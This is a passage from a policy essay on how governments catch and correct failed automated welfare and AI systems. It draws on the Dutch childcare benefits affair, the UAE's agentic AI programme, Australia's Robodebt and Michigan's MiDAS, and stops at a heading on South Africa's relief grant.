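| December 2020 | A parliamentary committee publishes *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government promises victims €30,000 each |
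| January 2021 | Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigns |
| February 2024 | A full parliamentary inquiry publishes *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice") |

Palmen's superiors didn't follow her advice, and parliament didn't see the memo until 2020. The ombudsman could only recommend compensation, which the office declined to pay at the time. Both warnings concerned a few hundred families, and neither led to a wider search for victims.

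In a 2024 letter, the Dutch cabinet recalled the 2020 committee's conclusion that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The 2024 inquiry criticised each branch of the state. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that the inquiry found the Council of State had approved the all-or-nothing approach for years while knowing its "disastrous consequences". The inquiry also found that most of parliament had failed as lawmaker and supervisor by passing the cabinet's poor laws and leaving the errors in place. MP Michiel van Nispen, who chaired the inquiry, said that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights". According to Dutch News, the inquiry also blamed MPs and the press for creating hype about fraud.

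That last finding is a problem for anyone who relies on the press to find bad systems. In 2013, journalists exposed a real failure, fraud that the office had missed, and politicians responded by pushing the office towards many more false positives. An interviewee in Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021) argues that the public had demanded zero tolerance and would do so again at the next story about cheats. He adds that administrative bodies had resisted the hard political line from the outset. So voters, reporters and MPs were giving the government plenty of feedback, but nearly all of it was about missed fraud.

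Jacobin's *The Dutch Government's Benefits Scandal Is Rooted in Stigma Against Welfare Recipients* (2021) describes families who had lost homes, jobs and partners, and a parent who took their own life after a demand for tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet lost less by resigning than it might seem, because an election was already due in March 2021. Rutte's party won the most seats, and he was prime minister of a new cabinet by January 2022.

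The government was also slow to answer the 2024 inquiry, which had warned that many of the errors were still in the system and that the next scandal "could easily happen again". The cabinet of the day left the substantive response to its successor, which replied in the Kabinet's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024) on 5 December 2024, more than nine months after the inquiry published its report.

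### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, the government had assessed all 69,000-plus applications for compensation, according to a letter to the Dutch parliament. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains official answers to questions from the lower house, puts the number of recognised victims at 43,753. After the full assessment, the average victim had received about €40,400. The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion, including just over €1.7 billion in these basic payments, and the government has budgeted more than €11 billion in total.

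Many parents lost more than the basic payment covers and can claim for the extra damage. By June 2026, more than 20,000 had done so, and the Ministerie van Financiën expects about 26,000 in total. Palmen wrote that the original route, through a damages committee, would have taken another ten to twenty years, so the government has been moving parents to faster routes. It aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027.

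That target looks doubtful. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH, a foundation that handles many of the claims, completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675. It had about 7,250 open claims in early July. At 300 a month, those alone would take until the middle of 2028.

Courts have struggled to speed up compensation decisions. By the end of 2025, judges had set the compensation office a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and the office had missed it in 14,083 cases, or 79 per cent. In June 2026, the Council of State concluded that financial penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reports that two lower courts have continued to impose them because they think parents would otherwise have no way to force a decision.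 Palmen accepts that the delays broke the law and says the system couldn't be scaled up to deal with so many parents. If she is right, the office is unable to comply, rather than stubborn as the argument describes.

The compensation office has also made errors, possibly in both directions. It turned down 14,805 parents after a quick first test, then recognised them after a full assessment. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the people the office had compensated weren't victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the claim concerns parents whom the government recognised because the tax office had supposedly stopped their benefit without writing to them first. Officials warned from the beginning that records of such letters existed. NRC's sources say senior officials and politicians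 ignored the warnings because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again.

Palmen calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argues that the records show that the office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent replied, and that a parent may have been a victim for several reasons at once. She refuses to reassess everyone, partly because the government promised parents they could keep the money, so the true number of victims remains unknown. If NRC is right, there are still about 24,000 real victims, several times the few thousand the government first expected, and leaders were again ignoring their own staff, this time while paying compensation.

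Money can't repair some of the harm. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government had promised to review the files of all the children whom the authorities removed from affected families, but won't do so for now. One couple's daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from foster care. On 25 November 2026, the court in The Hague held the state liable for damage to the children of the mother whose allowances it had withheld. The court called her case exceptional and said the ruling doesn't extend to every victim's children.

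### Correction or late exposure?

The affair supports several steps of the argument. Officials disbelieved parents, the highest administrative court deferred to the tax office for years, and leaders ignored an accurate internal warning. But the affair does not fit well with the claim that the press moves on, since *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws stayed with the story for more than two years and Dutch outlets were still reporting on the compensation in late 2026.

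The dates also seem to weaken the claim that exposure doesn't bring reversal. The anti-fraud teams stopped payments to the 300 families in 2014, more than four years before the national reporting began. The Council of State abandoned the strict rule 13 months after the reporting began, so most of the delay came before the affair was national news. The timing doesn't prove that the reports influenced the judges. The ombudsman's report was also public, but the strict rule lasted another 26 months after it. An official finding that few people read seems to have had much less effect than a story that ministers had to answer for every week.

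So the affair did lead to correction. The tax office stopped using nationality in the model and then retired the model itself, the court changed the rule, and the state has paid victims billions of euros. This came too late for many families, and repayment will take at least seven years from the promise of December 2020. The strongest reason for pessimism about open states is that they detect failures slowly and provide redress even more slowly. Reversal is the step that should fail if the argument is right, but it went comparatively well once the whole country was watching.

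The stronger conclusion, that regime type explains little, doesn't follow. An ombudsman, reporters, opposition and government MPs, and parents with lawyers exposed the affair. A closed state would have silenced some of them and might not have had the others. Much of what outsiders know about the Dutch delays also comes from the Dutch state, which publishes how many court deadlines it has missed. Showing that regime type matters little would require comparable failures in closed states that ended about as quickly, and these are very hard to find because closed states can hide their failures. The quick response to the false health codes in Henan isn't a good comparison, because the depositors were accusing city officials, whereas the Dutch parents were challenging a national policy that their highest administrative court had approved.

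Anyone who judges open states by their famous scandals will also underestimate how often their ordinary complaints procedures work, because software faults that staff fix within weeks rarely lead to parliamentary inquiries.

The Dutch also found it hard to check every claim carefully and still pay people quickly. Assessing damage individually was so slow that the original route would have taken decades. The cabinet imposed a flat payment of €30,000 from the top, which gave many parents a substantial sum much sooner but led to an argument about who deserved it.

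## The view that central drive can bring its own correction

The Dutch cabinet could promise every recognised parent €30,000 because it had the authority to impose one policy on the whole country. Defenders of central drive think this authority is useful well before anyone needs compensation, because the office that imposes a system can also count its errors and fix or withdraw it everywhere at once. They add that slow, scattered adoption also harms people, though this harm is rarely noticed.

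### What waiting costs

Take a widow who waits four months for her pension because the office has a backlog of paper files. No software has failed, so no incident database will list her, though good software might have paid her within a week. An agency that puts off better software goes on making its old mistakes in the meantime:

Extra people wronged by waiting = decisions per week × (old share wrong − new share wrong) × weeks of delay

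A hypothetical example shows when haste makes sense. An agency makes 20,000 decisions a week, and its clerks get 10 per cent of them wrong. Its new software gets either 4 per cent wrong (good) or 20 per cent wrong (bad), and a 12-week check would reveal with certainty which it is. If the software is good, waiting for the check leads to 14,400 wrong decisions that the agency could have avoided. If it is bad and the agency skips the check, the software makes 2,000 more wrong decisions a week than the clerks would, until someone stops it.

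| Weeks to stop a bad system | Extra wrong decisions | Skipping the check pays if the chance of bad software is below |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,000 | 47% |
| 52 | 104,000 | 12% |
| 150 | 300,000 | 5% |

So a government that stops bad systems within two months can reasonably gamble on software that is almost as likely to be bad as good. One that takes three years should check first unless it's about 95 per cent sure. The case for speed therefore depends on the correction lag, and central drive helps only if it really does shorten that lag. (The sums also treat every wrong decision as equally harmful, which is generous to the software if its typical error is a false debt and the clerks' typical error is a late payment.)

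The benefits of adoption are also less certain than the example assumes. The OECD lists inaction as one of five types of risk that governments using AI should manage. But it also reports that although AI makes individual workers more productive, the evidence for gains across whole organisations is weak. A minister who argues that delay is hurting people needs to know how often the clerks were wrong, and an office that has never audited its clerks won't have that figure.

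### One system or fifty

Errors are hard to see when offices adopt AI separately. Suppose fifty offices use the same product, each on 400 cases a week, and a fault spoils one case in 1,000. Each office will meet the fault about once every two and a half weeks and will probably take it for a fluke. A central team with access to all 20,000 cases would see 20 spoiled cases a week. China's city-run Health Codes probably had this problem, since a hotline worker in Tianjin would have had little way of knowing whether users elsewhere were getting the same unexplained red codes.

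A central team can also measure results without asking the officials it is judging, as China did when it automated its pollution monitors. Once the team finds a fault in shared software, it can fix the fault for every office at once, instead of waiting for each office to notice the problem, agree to fix it and pay its own contractor.

But a fault in a shared system affects every office at once. If fifty offices use separate systems, each with a one-in-ten chance of a serious fault, about five will have one, and the other 45 will show what normal results look like. If all fifty share one system, there is a one-in-ten chance that they all have the fault. The expected number of faulty offices is the same, but in the bad case no unaffected office remains for comparison. So although central adoption makes small faults easier to spot, it makes a large fault harder to spot when its results look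 normal. A central team could avoid this by keeping a random sample of cases under the old procedure, though an official with a conversion target has little reason to volunteer for that.

### Falling behind and rushing to catch up

Vaintrob (2025) makes a longer-term argument about the US federal government in *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research group Forethought. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely to be AI-related as public-sector ones, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90 per cent of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were especially far behind. Vaintrob blames convoluted procurement, old computer systems, a shortage of technical staff and poor incentives, since officials who try something new take a risk for little reward. The gap should widen because organisations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use it better.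 A government that can't keep up will struggle to supervise AI companies and may come to depend on them.

Vaintrob also argues that moving slowly now makes a rush more likely later. Pressure to automate builds until a crisis, or a new administration's change of priorities, leads agencies to adopt AI quickly, with little time for testing or security. By then the systems will probably be more capable and more dangerous to deploy untested, and the government will have less bargaining power with the few companies that sell them. Agencies that start early can build expertise and test as they go. Vaintrob wants a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, because agencies under pressure will drop burdensome ones when they are most needed.

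There is some evidence for this. According to the OECD, the pandemic exposed gaps and worsened existing problems where governments hadn't used digital tools effectively, and they are still working on those problems. A change of priorities can also cause a rush, as when a US government team wrote an AI tool in 2025 to pick out veterans' contracts for cancellation. But China wasn't behind in digital technology in 2020, and its cities still rushed out their Health Codes. Experience with digital tools evidently doesn't stop a government from rushing in a crisis, and it may make rushing easier.

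Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the government digital services group Code for America, makes a related argument in *Recoding America* (2023). Officials often write down every requirement before they hire a contractor, and the software then takes years to arrive. By the time the public tries it, changing anything important is slow and expensive. Pahlka argues that this kind of procurement cuts governments off from their users, and that they should instead release something small, watch people use it and revise it. If she's right, a long approval process that seems cautious can delay the first useful complaint by years.

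Both arguments favour starting early, which is different from setting a deadline. Vaintrob recommends steady adoption, warns that hasty adoption could backfire, and thinks it is a mistake to treat the choice as simply speeding up or slowing down. Pahlka's method needs staff who can report that the first version is bad and then take the time to change it. A national target could help by forcing reluctant offices to try something, but it could easily make it harder for staff to report problems and fix them.

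### The Emirates' two-year target

The United Arab Emirates has ordered half of its federal sectors, services and operations to move to agentic AI, the most ambitious current attempt to adopt AI by central drive. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced the order on 23 April 2026 and said the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the work, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce. The Dubai Media Office describes a phased rollout, with continuous assessment of performance and impact before wider use.

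At the same meeting, the cabinet replaced ministries' separate approaches to services with a single federal model and approved a guide that encourages feasibility studies and pilots. As written, these policies are close to what defenders of central drive want. The cabinet also decided that offices should collect data once and share it. People then don't have to give the same information repeatedly, but a wrong entry can spread from one office to another, as fraud labels did in the Netherlands.

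Supporters see the timetable as a way to learn. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, calls it ambitious but says it will be a chance to find out "what works and what doesn't". The country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told a government retreat in May that states that fall behind risk a widening capability gap. Vaintrob makes a similar argument about the United States.

The first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, were also launched at that retreat, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. They sound much more modest than the April announcement. The customer service agent gives human staff faster access to information, and the procurement agent supports procurement teams. If that is all they do, a person still has a chance to catch most errors before they reach the public. The tax agent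 looks more worrying from the outside, because a wrong audit can cost someone money.

In June, the government told 50 federal entities to choose one service or operation each and launch it with agentic AI within 90 days, according to Aletihad's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* (2026). Officials discussed choosing operations by volume, number of people served, clarity of procedures and quality of data. These are sensible tests of whether automation will work. But a fault in a high-volume operation will also hurt more people, and the published criteria don't include how badly a mistake would hurt each person.

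The 90 days ended on 8 September. The next day, a ministerial council reviewed a first phase that had focused on building skills, surveying services and setting priorities. Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reports that the projects submitted by ministries would launch in the next phase. The offices may have missed their deadline, or "launch" may never have meant public use, since the last of the 90-day programme's three stages was only to plan the implementation. A missed deadline might even be a good sign if the central team had decided that some services weren't ready, but the government hasn't explained the timing.

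The cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, seven months into the two years. It also approved FedAI, a platform on which federal offices can build, run and share agents. Two days later, the government announced its first 17 partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). Shared agents would let engineers fix a fault once for every office, and competing suppliers could in principle check one another's models.

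Speed will matter most with Mira, an assistant through which people will request government services in their own language. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* reports that Mira will be available from March 2027 to everyone who uses federal services, and the cabinet has ordered every federal entity to connect to it on a set timetable. Whether this is fast adoption in the sense used here depends on whether anyone checks the results of early requests before the general launch.

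### What the government has published

The November strategy has several numerical targets. Each would need a different kind of evidence.

| Target | What would show that the government has met it |
|---|---|
| Agentic AI supports 50% of operations, services and procedures | A full list of operations, and a rule for when one counts as converted |
| Operations and strategy-making take at least 50% less time | Average times before and after |
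| Quality and accuracy of outputs improve by 90% | Error rates before and after |
| At least 90% of agentic models run inside secure government infrastructure | A register of models |
| 80,000 federal employees trained | Training records |

The accuracy target is the most relevant one and the hardest to interpret. If an office already gets 95 per cent of its decisions right, it can't become 90 per cent more accurate. The government may mean that errors should fall by 90 per cent, in this case from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Even then, outsiders would need to know the starting error rate.

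The results published so far mostly cover volume, speed and satisfaction. Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* reports that federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year and that satisfaction with priority services was 92 per cent. An error in one of every 1,000 transactions would mean more than 308,000 errors a year, yet the satisfaction rate might hardly change.

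The UAE Ministry of Finance's call centre, which uses generative AI, is a more detailed example. The ministry's *Ministry of Finance Integrates Generative AI into Call Centre* (2026) reports that staff and software resolved 97.11 per cent of enquiries at the first contact, against a target of 90 per cent, and that callers waited eight seconds on average. The centre beat every target, and these are real benefits to callers. But a caller who gets a confident wrong answer about a tax rule may be satisfied and count as a success, and may only discover the error when they are penalised. The ministry also gives a service quality score of 92.41 per cent without explaining whether it includes the accuracy of answers, and it doesn't give an error rate.

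A search for reported harm won't settle the question either. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, classifies the programme as a hazard and states that no harm has occurred. The entry dates from the programme's announcement in April, before any of its agents existed.

### Who could contradict a minister?

Critics object that the Emirates judge ministers and directors general partly on speed and let the same people measure failure. The minister or head of each entity leads the team that sets its targets and the indicators for evaluating them, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Sheikh Mohammed has also said that AI will "even evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time", and the June workshop made internal audit one of the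 project's ten areas of work.

Software can usefully check other software for missing documents, slow cases or contradictory results, but it can miss errors when both misread a rule in the same way. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors, 800 of them because it has misread a rule. An independent reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors finds 700. An evaluator built on the same misreading misses all 800, catches 70 per cent of the other 200 and reports 140. The minister sees only those 140 errors and has no reason to look for a misread rule.

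The government replies that it scores more than speed. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* quotes Sheikh Mohammed's list of measures as "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI". A minister who launches a badly flawed service on time should therefore lose marks for quality.

This is a fair reply as far as it goes, but a quality score can make concealment worse if it relies on what ministers report. Suppose that stopping to fix a fault costs a minister 20 points for lateness, and that getting caught hiding it costs 100. He does better to own up if the chance of getting caught is above 20 per cent. Now suppose a quality score takes away another 10 points for every fault he reports. He will own up only if that chance is above 30 per cent. The score works as intended if someone else samples his cases, because then he is likely to lose the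 points anyway. (The points are invented, as the government hasn't published how it weighs speed against quality.)

The central taskforce could do this sampling, since it has the authority to demand any ministry's files. Al Gergawi's team already monitors implementation regularly. The team has good reason to expose one slow or careless ministry, but much less reason to announce that its own programme is going badly as a whole, so the country would need someone outside the programme to report that.

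The press is in a poor position to help catch failures. The Emirates ranked 158th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2026, up from 164th in 2025, according to State Media Monitor (2026). Darwish and Almansoori say in *United Arab Emirates*, a country report on journalism, that outlets there have long tailored their editorial policies to support government development. Much of the public record of the AI programme comes from the state news agency and government press offices.

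Courts can hear individual disputes, but the country's seven hereditary rulers hold ultimate judicial, executive and legislative authority, according to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026). A judge who declared a whole system unlawful would be ruling against a programme the president had ordered. The state audit body is more promising because its mandate covers federal entities, which would include most of this programme. But it didn't release public information about its reports, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2023* (2023). An unpublished audit can still lead a minister to fix a fault, but residents affected by the fault can't learn from it that others have the same problem.

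Ordinary complaints may work better than any of these. Someone who disputes a licence fee isn't attacking the government, and officials who want high satisfaction scores have a reason to help her. The Emirates also compete for companies and skilled workers who could move elsewhere, so the state should eventually lose some of them if service stays bad. But Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates*, a report on internet freedom, describes surveillance and arrests of ordinary users for peaceful activity online, and few people will know in advance when a complaint about software will be treated as criticism of the state. Noncitizens, the overwhelming majority of the population, have another reason for caution if their right to stay depends on the same government, and services for residents are among the first it plans to convert.

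### What it's too early to know

The deadline falls in April 2028, and most of the planned agents had not launched when the government reviewed the project in September 2026. Nobody can yet say whether the agents make more mistakes than the clerks they assist or replace, or how much of the decision-making they will take over. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that the official Huda Al Hashimi described the principle in August as "Human leads, AI enables", which is hard to reconcile with agents that decide for themselves. A ministry could meet the 50 per cent target by giving its staff a search tool or by letting software refuse applications, and these carry very different risks.

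The programme also hasn't tested the main claim, that an office with the power to impose a system will use the same power to withdraw it. Only a serious fault would test that. If the government announced one, stopped the agent across every ministry within weeks and repaid the people it had harmed, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If no such announcement comes by 2028, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the agents worked well or whether nobody was able to report their failures.

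## How long failed welfare systems ran in open states

When a welfare system fails in an open state, court files and inquiries usually show who knew about the fault, when they knew and how long the system kept running. These records make it possible to check the claim that open states correct their mistakes quickly. This section examines Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, which demanded money from people who didn't owe it, and South Africa's vetting of applicants for a relief grant, which withheld money from people who qualified for it.

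The key dates are those of the first harm, warning, press report and ruling against the system, followed by the reversal and the redress. Robodebt is the best documented case because an Australian royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, made thousands of internal documents public.

### A debt made from an average

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's figure is the total an employer paid over a longer period, often a year. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment on the latest compensation deal, Robodebt spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged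 figure was higher, the person had to explain the difference, and anyone who couldn't owed the government money.

For example, a shop worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, a total of A$13,000. She then loses her job and lawfully claims benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the software divides her A$13,000 by 26 fortnights.

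| | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit claimed? | No | Yes |

She now seems to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefit. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The software decides that she got A$200 too much in each of 13 fortnights and charges her A$2,600. A 10 per cent penalty, which the department often added, brings the bill to A$2,860. (The benefit rule is invented, but the averaging is real.)

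Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns A$500 every fortnight all year, but it goes wrong when pay varies. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the royal commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to these errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Officials seldom averaged incomes before Robodebt. When they did, they usually had the person's agreement and some other evidence that the pay was regular, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Robodebt averaged the income of anyone who didn't provide better evidence, sometimes about a job from five years earlier. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each tax year, but Robodebt started with 866,857 possible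 overpayments from three years, according to the commission's findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

### Warnings before the first debt

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and collected debts, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind them. When Human Services proposed the scheme in 2014, a Social Services lawyer advised that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. That year, Human Services also compared averaged debts with the amounts staff worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. So people inside the government had reason to doubt the scheme's legality and accuracy at least six months before it began.

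Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, was promising to be a "welfare cop" and wanted savings in time for the 2015 budget. On 20 February 2015, he signed a briefing that warned that the scheme needed new legislation. By 3 March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that didn't mention averaging and implied that no legislation was needed. It said the department wouldn't change how it assessed income. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, with a start date of 1 July.

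The royal commission found that Human Services then concentrated on removing obstacles to the launch. It ran a pilot on 2,600 people in May and June, and about 60 per cent never responded. At that rate, about 60 per cent of the full scheme's cases would end in averaged debts that were probably wrong. The pilot had exposed the fault, but a general manager decided not to send the written brief on the results to the head of the department. The department head may have heard the results in conversation. If she didn't, the commission thought, it was because her staff were afraid to give her bad news.

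This closely resembles what Farrell and colleagues describe in autocracies, where subordinates hide bad news from a leader who has already announced what he wants. Officials in a democracy gave the cabinet a misleading proposal because they were under pressure to deliver savings by a deadline, even though they would not have gone to prison for speaking up. Australia's newspapers and courts could do little at this stage because the public description of the scheme left out the part that was wrong.

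### Nearly three years after the headlines

The first version began on 1 July 2015, and staff did much of the work by hand. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, started raising concerns with her superiors in early 2016. The online version went live that July. Shortly before Christmas, the government moved from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Staff had once reviewed about that many for a whole tax year.

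Complaints and press reports multiplied in December 2016, and by January the scheme was a national controversy. The royal commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, made some improvements but did not end averaging. He added a manual step before averaging, and for several months the department stopped averaging the incomes of people who had received a first letter but hadn't completed a review. He also used information about individual benefit recipients in the media, which the commission judged an abuse of power that discouraged criticism. By July 2017, he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor.

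About 80 per cent of the letters the department sent from July to December 2016 had led to a debt, a figure it could also cite in its defence. The figure didn't measure errors, though critics took it to mean that the error rate was 20 per cent. A false debt like the shop worker's would count towards the 80 per cent, so every false debt made the scheme look more accurate. In later years, the department used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of the debts.

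People could dispute a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which began to overturn debts calculated by averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it didn't provide enough evidence of a debt. The government didn't appeal or change the method. A minister in a later government said the tribunal had rejected averaging in 424 cases, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

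A single ruling cancelled only one person's debt. Hearings at this level were private, as a judge explains in the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, so other people with debts calculated by averaging had little chance of learning that the tribunal had rejected the method. The department did know, because its chief lawyer had a summary of Carney's ruling by 18 May 2017.

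The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into the scheme in early 2017 and asked for the legal advice. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with the false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process. In April, the ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

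This investigation probably did more harm than good. Both departments quoted its report to critics, and Michael Keenan, who became human services minister that December, said he had relied on it. Without the report, he might at least have asked whether anyone had checked the law.

Two outside firms also looked at the scheme. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers had almost finished a critical report in 2017 when the head of Human Services decided not to accept it. In August 2018, Social Services received draft legal advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. The department paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised, and the government kept raising unlawful debts for more than a year.

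The scheme ended after two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The first, Ms Masterton, filed her case on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. Deanna Amato filed the second in June. The royal commission found that in both cases the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging.

But Masterton's case led the department to ask the government's own lawyers about her chances. They thought she had a good case and suggested getting a senior opinion. On 24 September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, delivered an opinion confirming that averaging broke the law. The minister heard about it five weeks later. On 19 November, he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone, and the scheme closed altogether on 30 June 2020.

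Robodebt ran for four years and four months counting from the manual version, or three years and four months from the online launch. It continued for 32 months after Carney's ruling and for nearly three years after it became a national controversy. Publicity led to better letters and more staff, but the unlawful method stayed in place. In the Dutch childcare affair, the strict rule ended 13 months after national reporting began.

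### Refunds, compensation and sanctions

The government repaid the money quite quickly once it gave in. In May 2020, six months after the halt, it promised to refund what it had collected. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

Compensation for the harm has taken much longer. The government settled a class action in November 2020, and victims shared about A$112 million in 2022. Documents from the royal commission then supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that they knew or didn't care that people would probably be harmed. In September 2024, two victims sought to reopen the settlement. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a second settlement, which provided another A$475 million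 in compensation.

Victims can accept a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment that could bring more. The deal also covers people who suffered a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt contributed to that death. Justice Beach expected the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028. Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that in August 2026 the company that had helped fund the litigation went to the appeals court over its payout.

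The sanctions have been light. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading Social Services while officials prepared the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. Neither official will face prosecution over these findings, because key admissions they made to the investigators aren't admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence is too weak.

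The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion up to mid-2022, but the royal commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the second settlement.

### How many victims?

Published counts of Robodebt's victims differ by well over 100,000 because they measure different things.

| Count | What it measures |
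|---|---|
| More than 500,000 | People whom the government describes as victims |
| 470,000 | Debts that the government promised in May 2020 to refund |
| About 433,000 | People from whom the government claimed an unlawful debt |
| About 381,000 | People who paid some or all of one |
| About 125,000 | People registered for the 2026 compensation |

The two middle counts of people come from Beach, and they differ because about 52,000 people got a false debt but never paid any of it. The 381,000 who did pay lost A$751 million, or just under A$2,000 each on average. The figure of 470,000 in *Government to repay 470,000 unlawful robodebts* (Carney, 2020) is a count of debts, and one person could have several.

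The highest figure comes from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which doesn't define "victim". That figure may include people who received a letter and had to search for old payslips but never had an averaged debt. These people get nothing from the settlement. The best figure for measuring wrong decisions is 433,000, but 381,000 is better for counting the people the state had to repay.

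The much smaller number of registrations in The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) doesn't mean that the other victims were unharmed. Unlike the first settlement, the second required people to register, and some group members objected that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to.

### Michigan stopped early and paid late

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let MiDAS decide by itself whether claimants had committed fraud. According to Bridge Michigan (2024), the state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed large penalties automatically. The state also took money from people's pay and tax refunds. Like Robodebt, MiDAS was also used to search old claims, going back six years.

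The well-known 93 per cent error rate for MiDAS doesn't apply to every case. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) gives it as the result of an initial state review of more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies it only to findings that no human had reviewed, which fits the other numbers better. If 93 per cent of 50,000 findings had been wrong, there would have been about 46,500 false accusations, but the University of Michigan (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The overall error rate was therefore probably nearer 80 per cent.

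In February 2016 the state auditor reported that, of the fraud findings that people appealed, only 8 per cent were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Innocent people are more likely to appeal, so this rate may exaggerate the share of all findings that were false. But many innocent people never appealed. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency hadn't given the accused proper notice, which meant they couldn't appeal in time. As a result, the agency also missed the complaints that would have exposed its error rate.

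The automated decisions stopped after 22 months, less than half as long as Robodebt lasted. They stopped in 2015, the same year claimants sued the agency, so it is unclear from the dates alone whether legal pressure ended the practice or the agency was already changing course. The agency agreed to refunds in early 2017, when it settled a separate federal lawsuit.

Damages took far longer, partly because the state argued until the supreme court ruled in July 2022 that it didn't have to pay them. A judge gave final approval to the $20 million settlement in January 2024, a year after preliminary approval.

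Claimants qualified for a share of the $20 million only if the state had seized their pay or other assets on or after 9 March 2015, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Michigan Public (2022) adds that this had to be the first time the state took their money. Someone whose wages the state first seized in 2014, when the system had been running for months, therefore got no share.

### South Africa's relief grant

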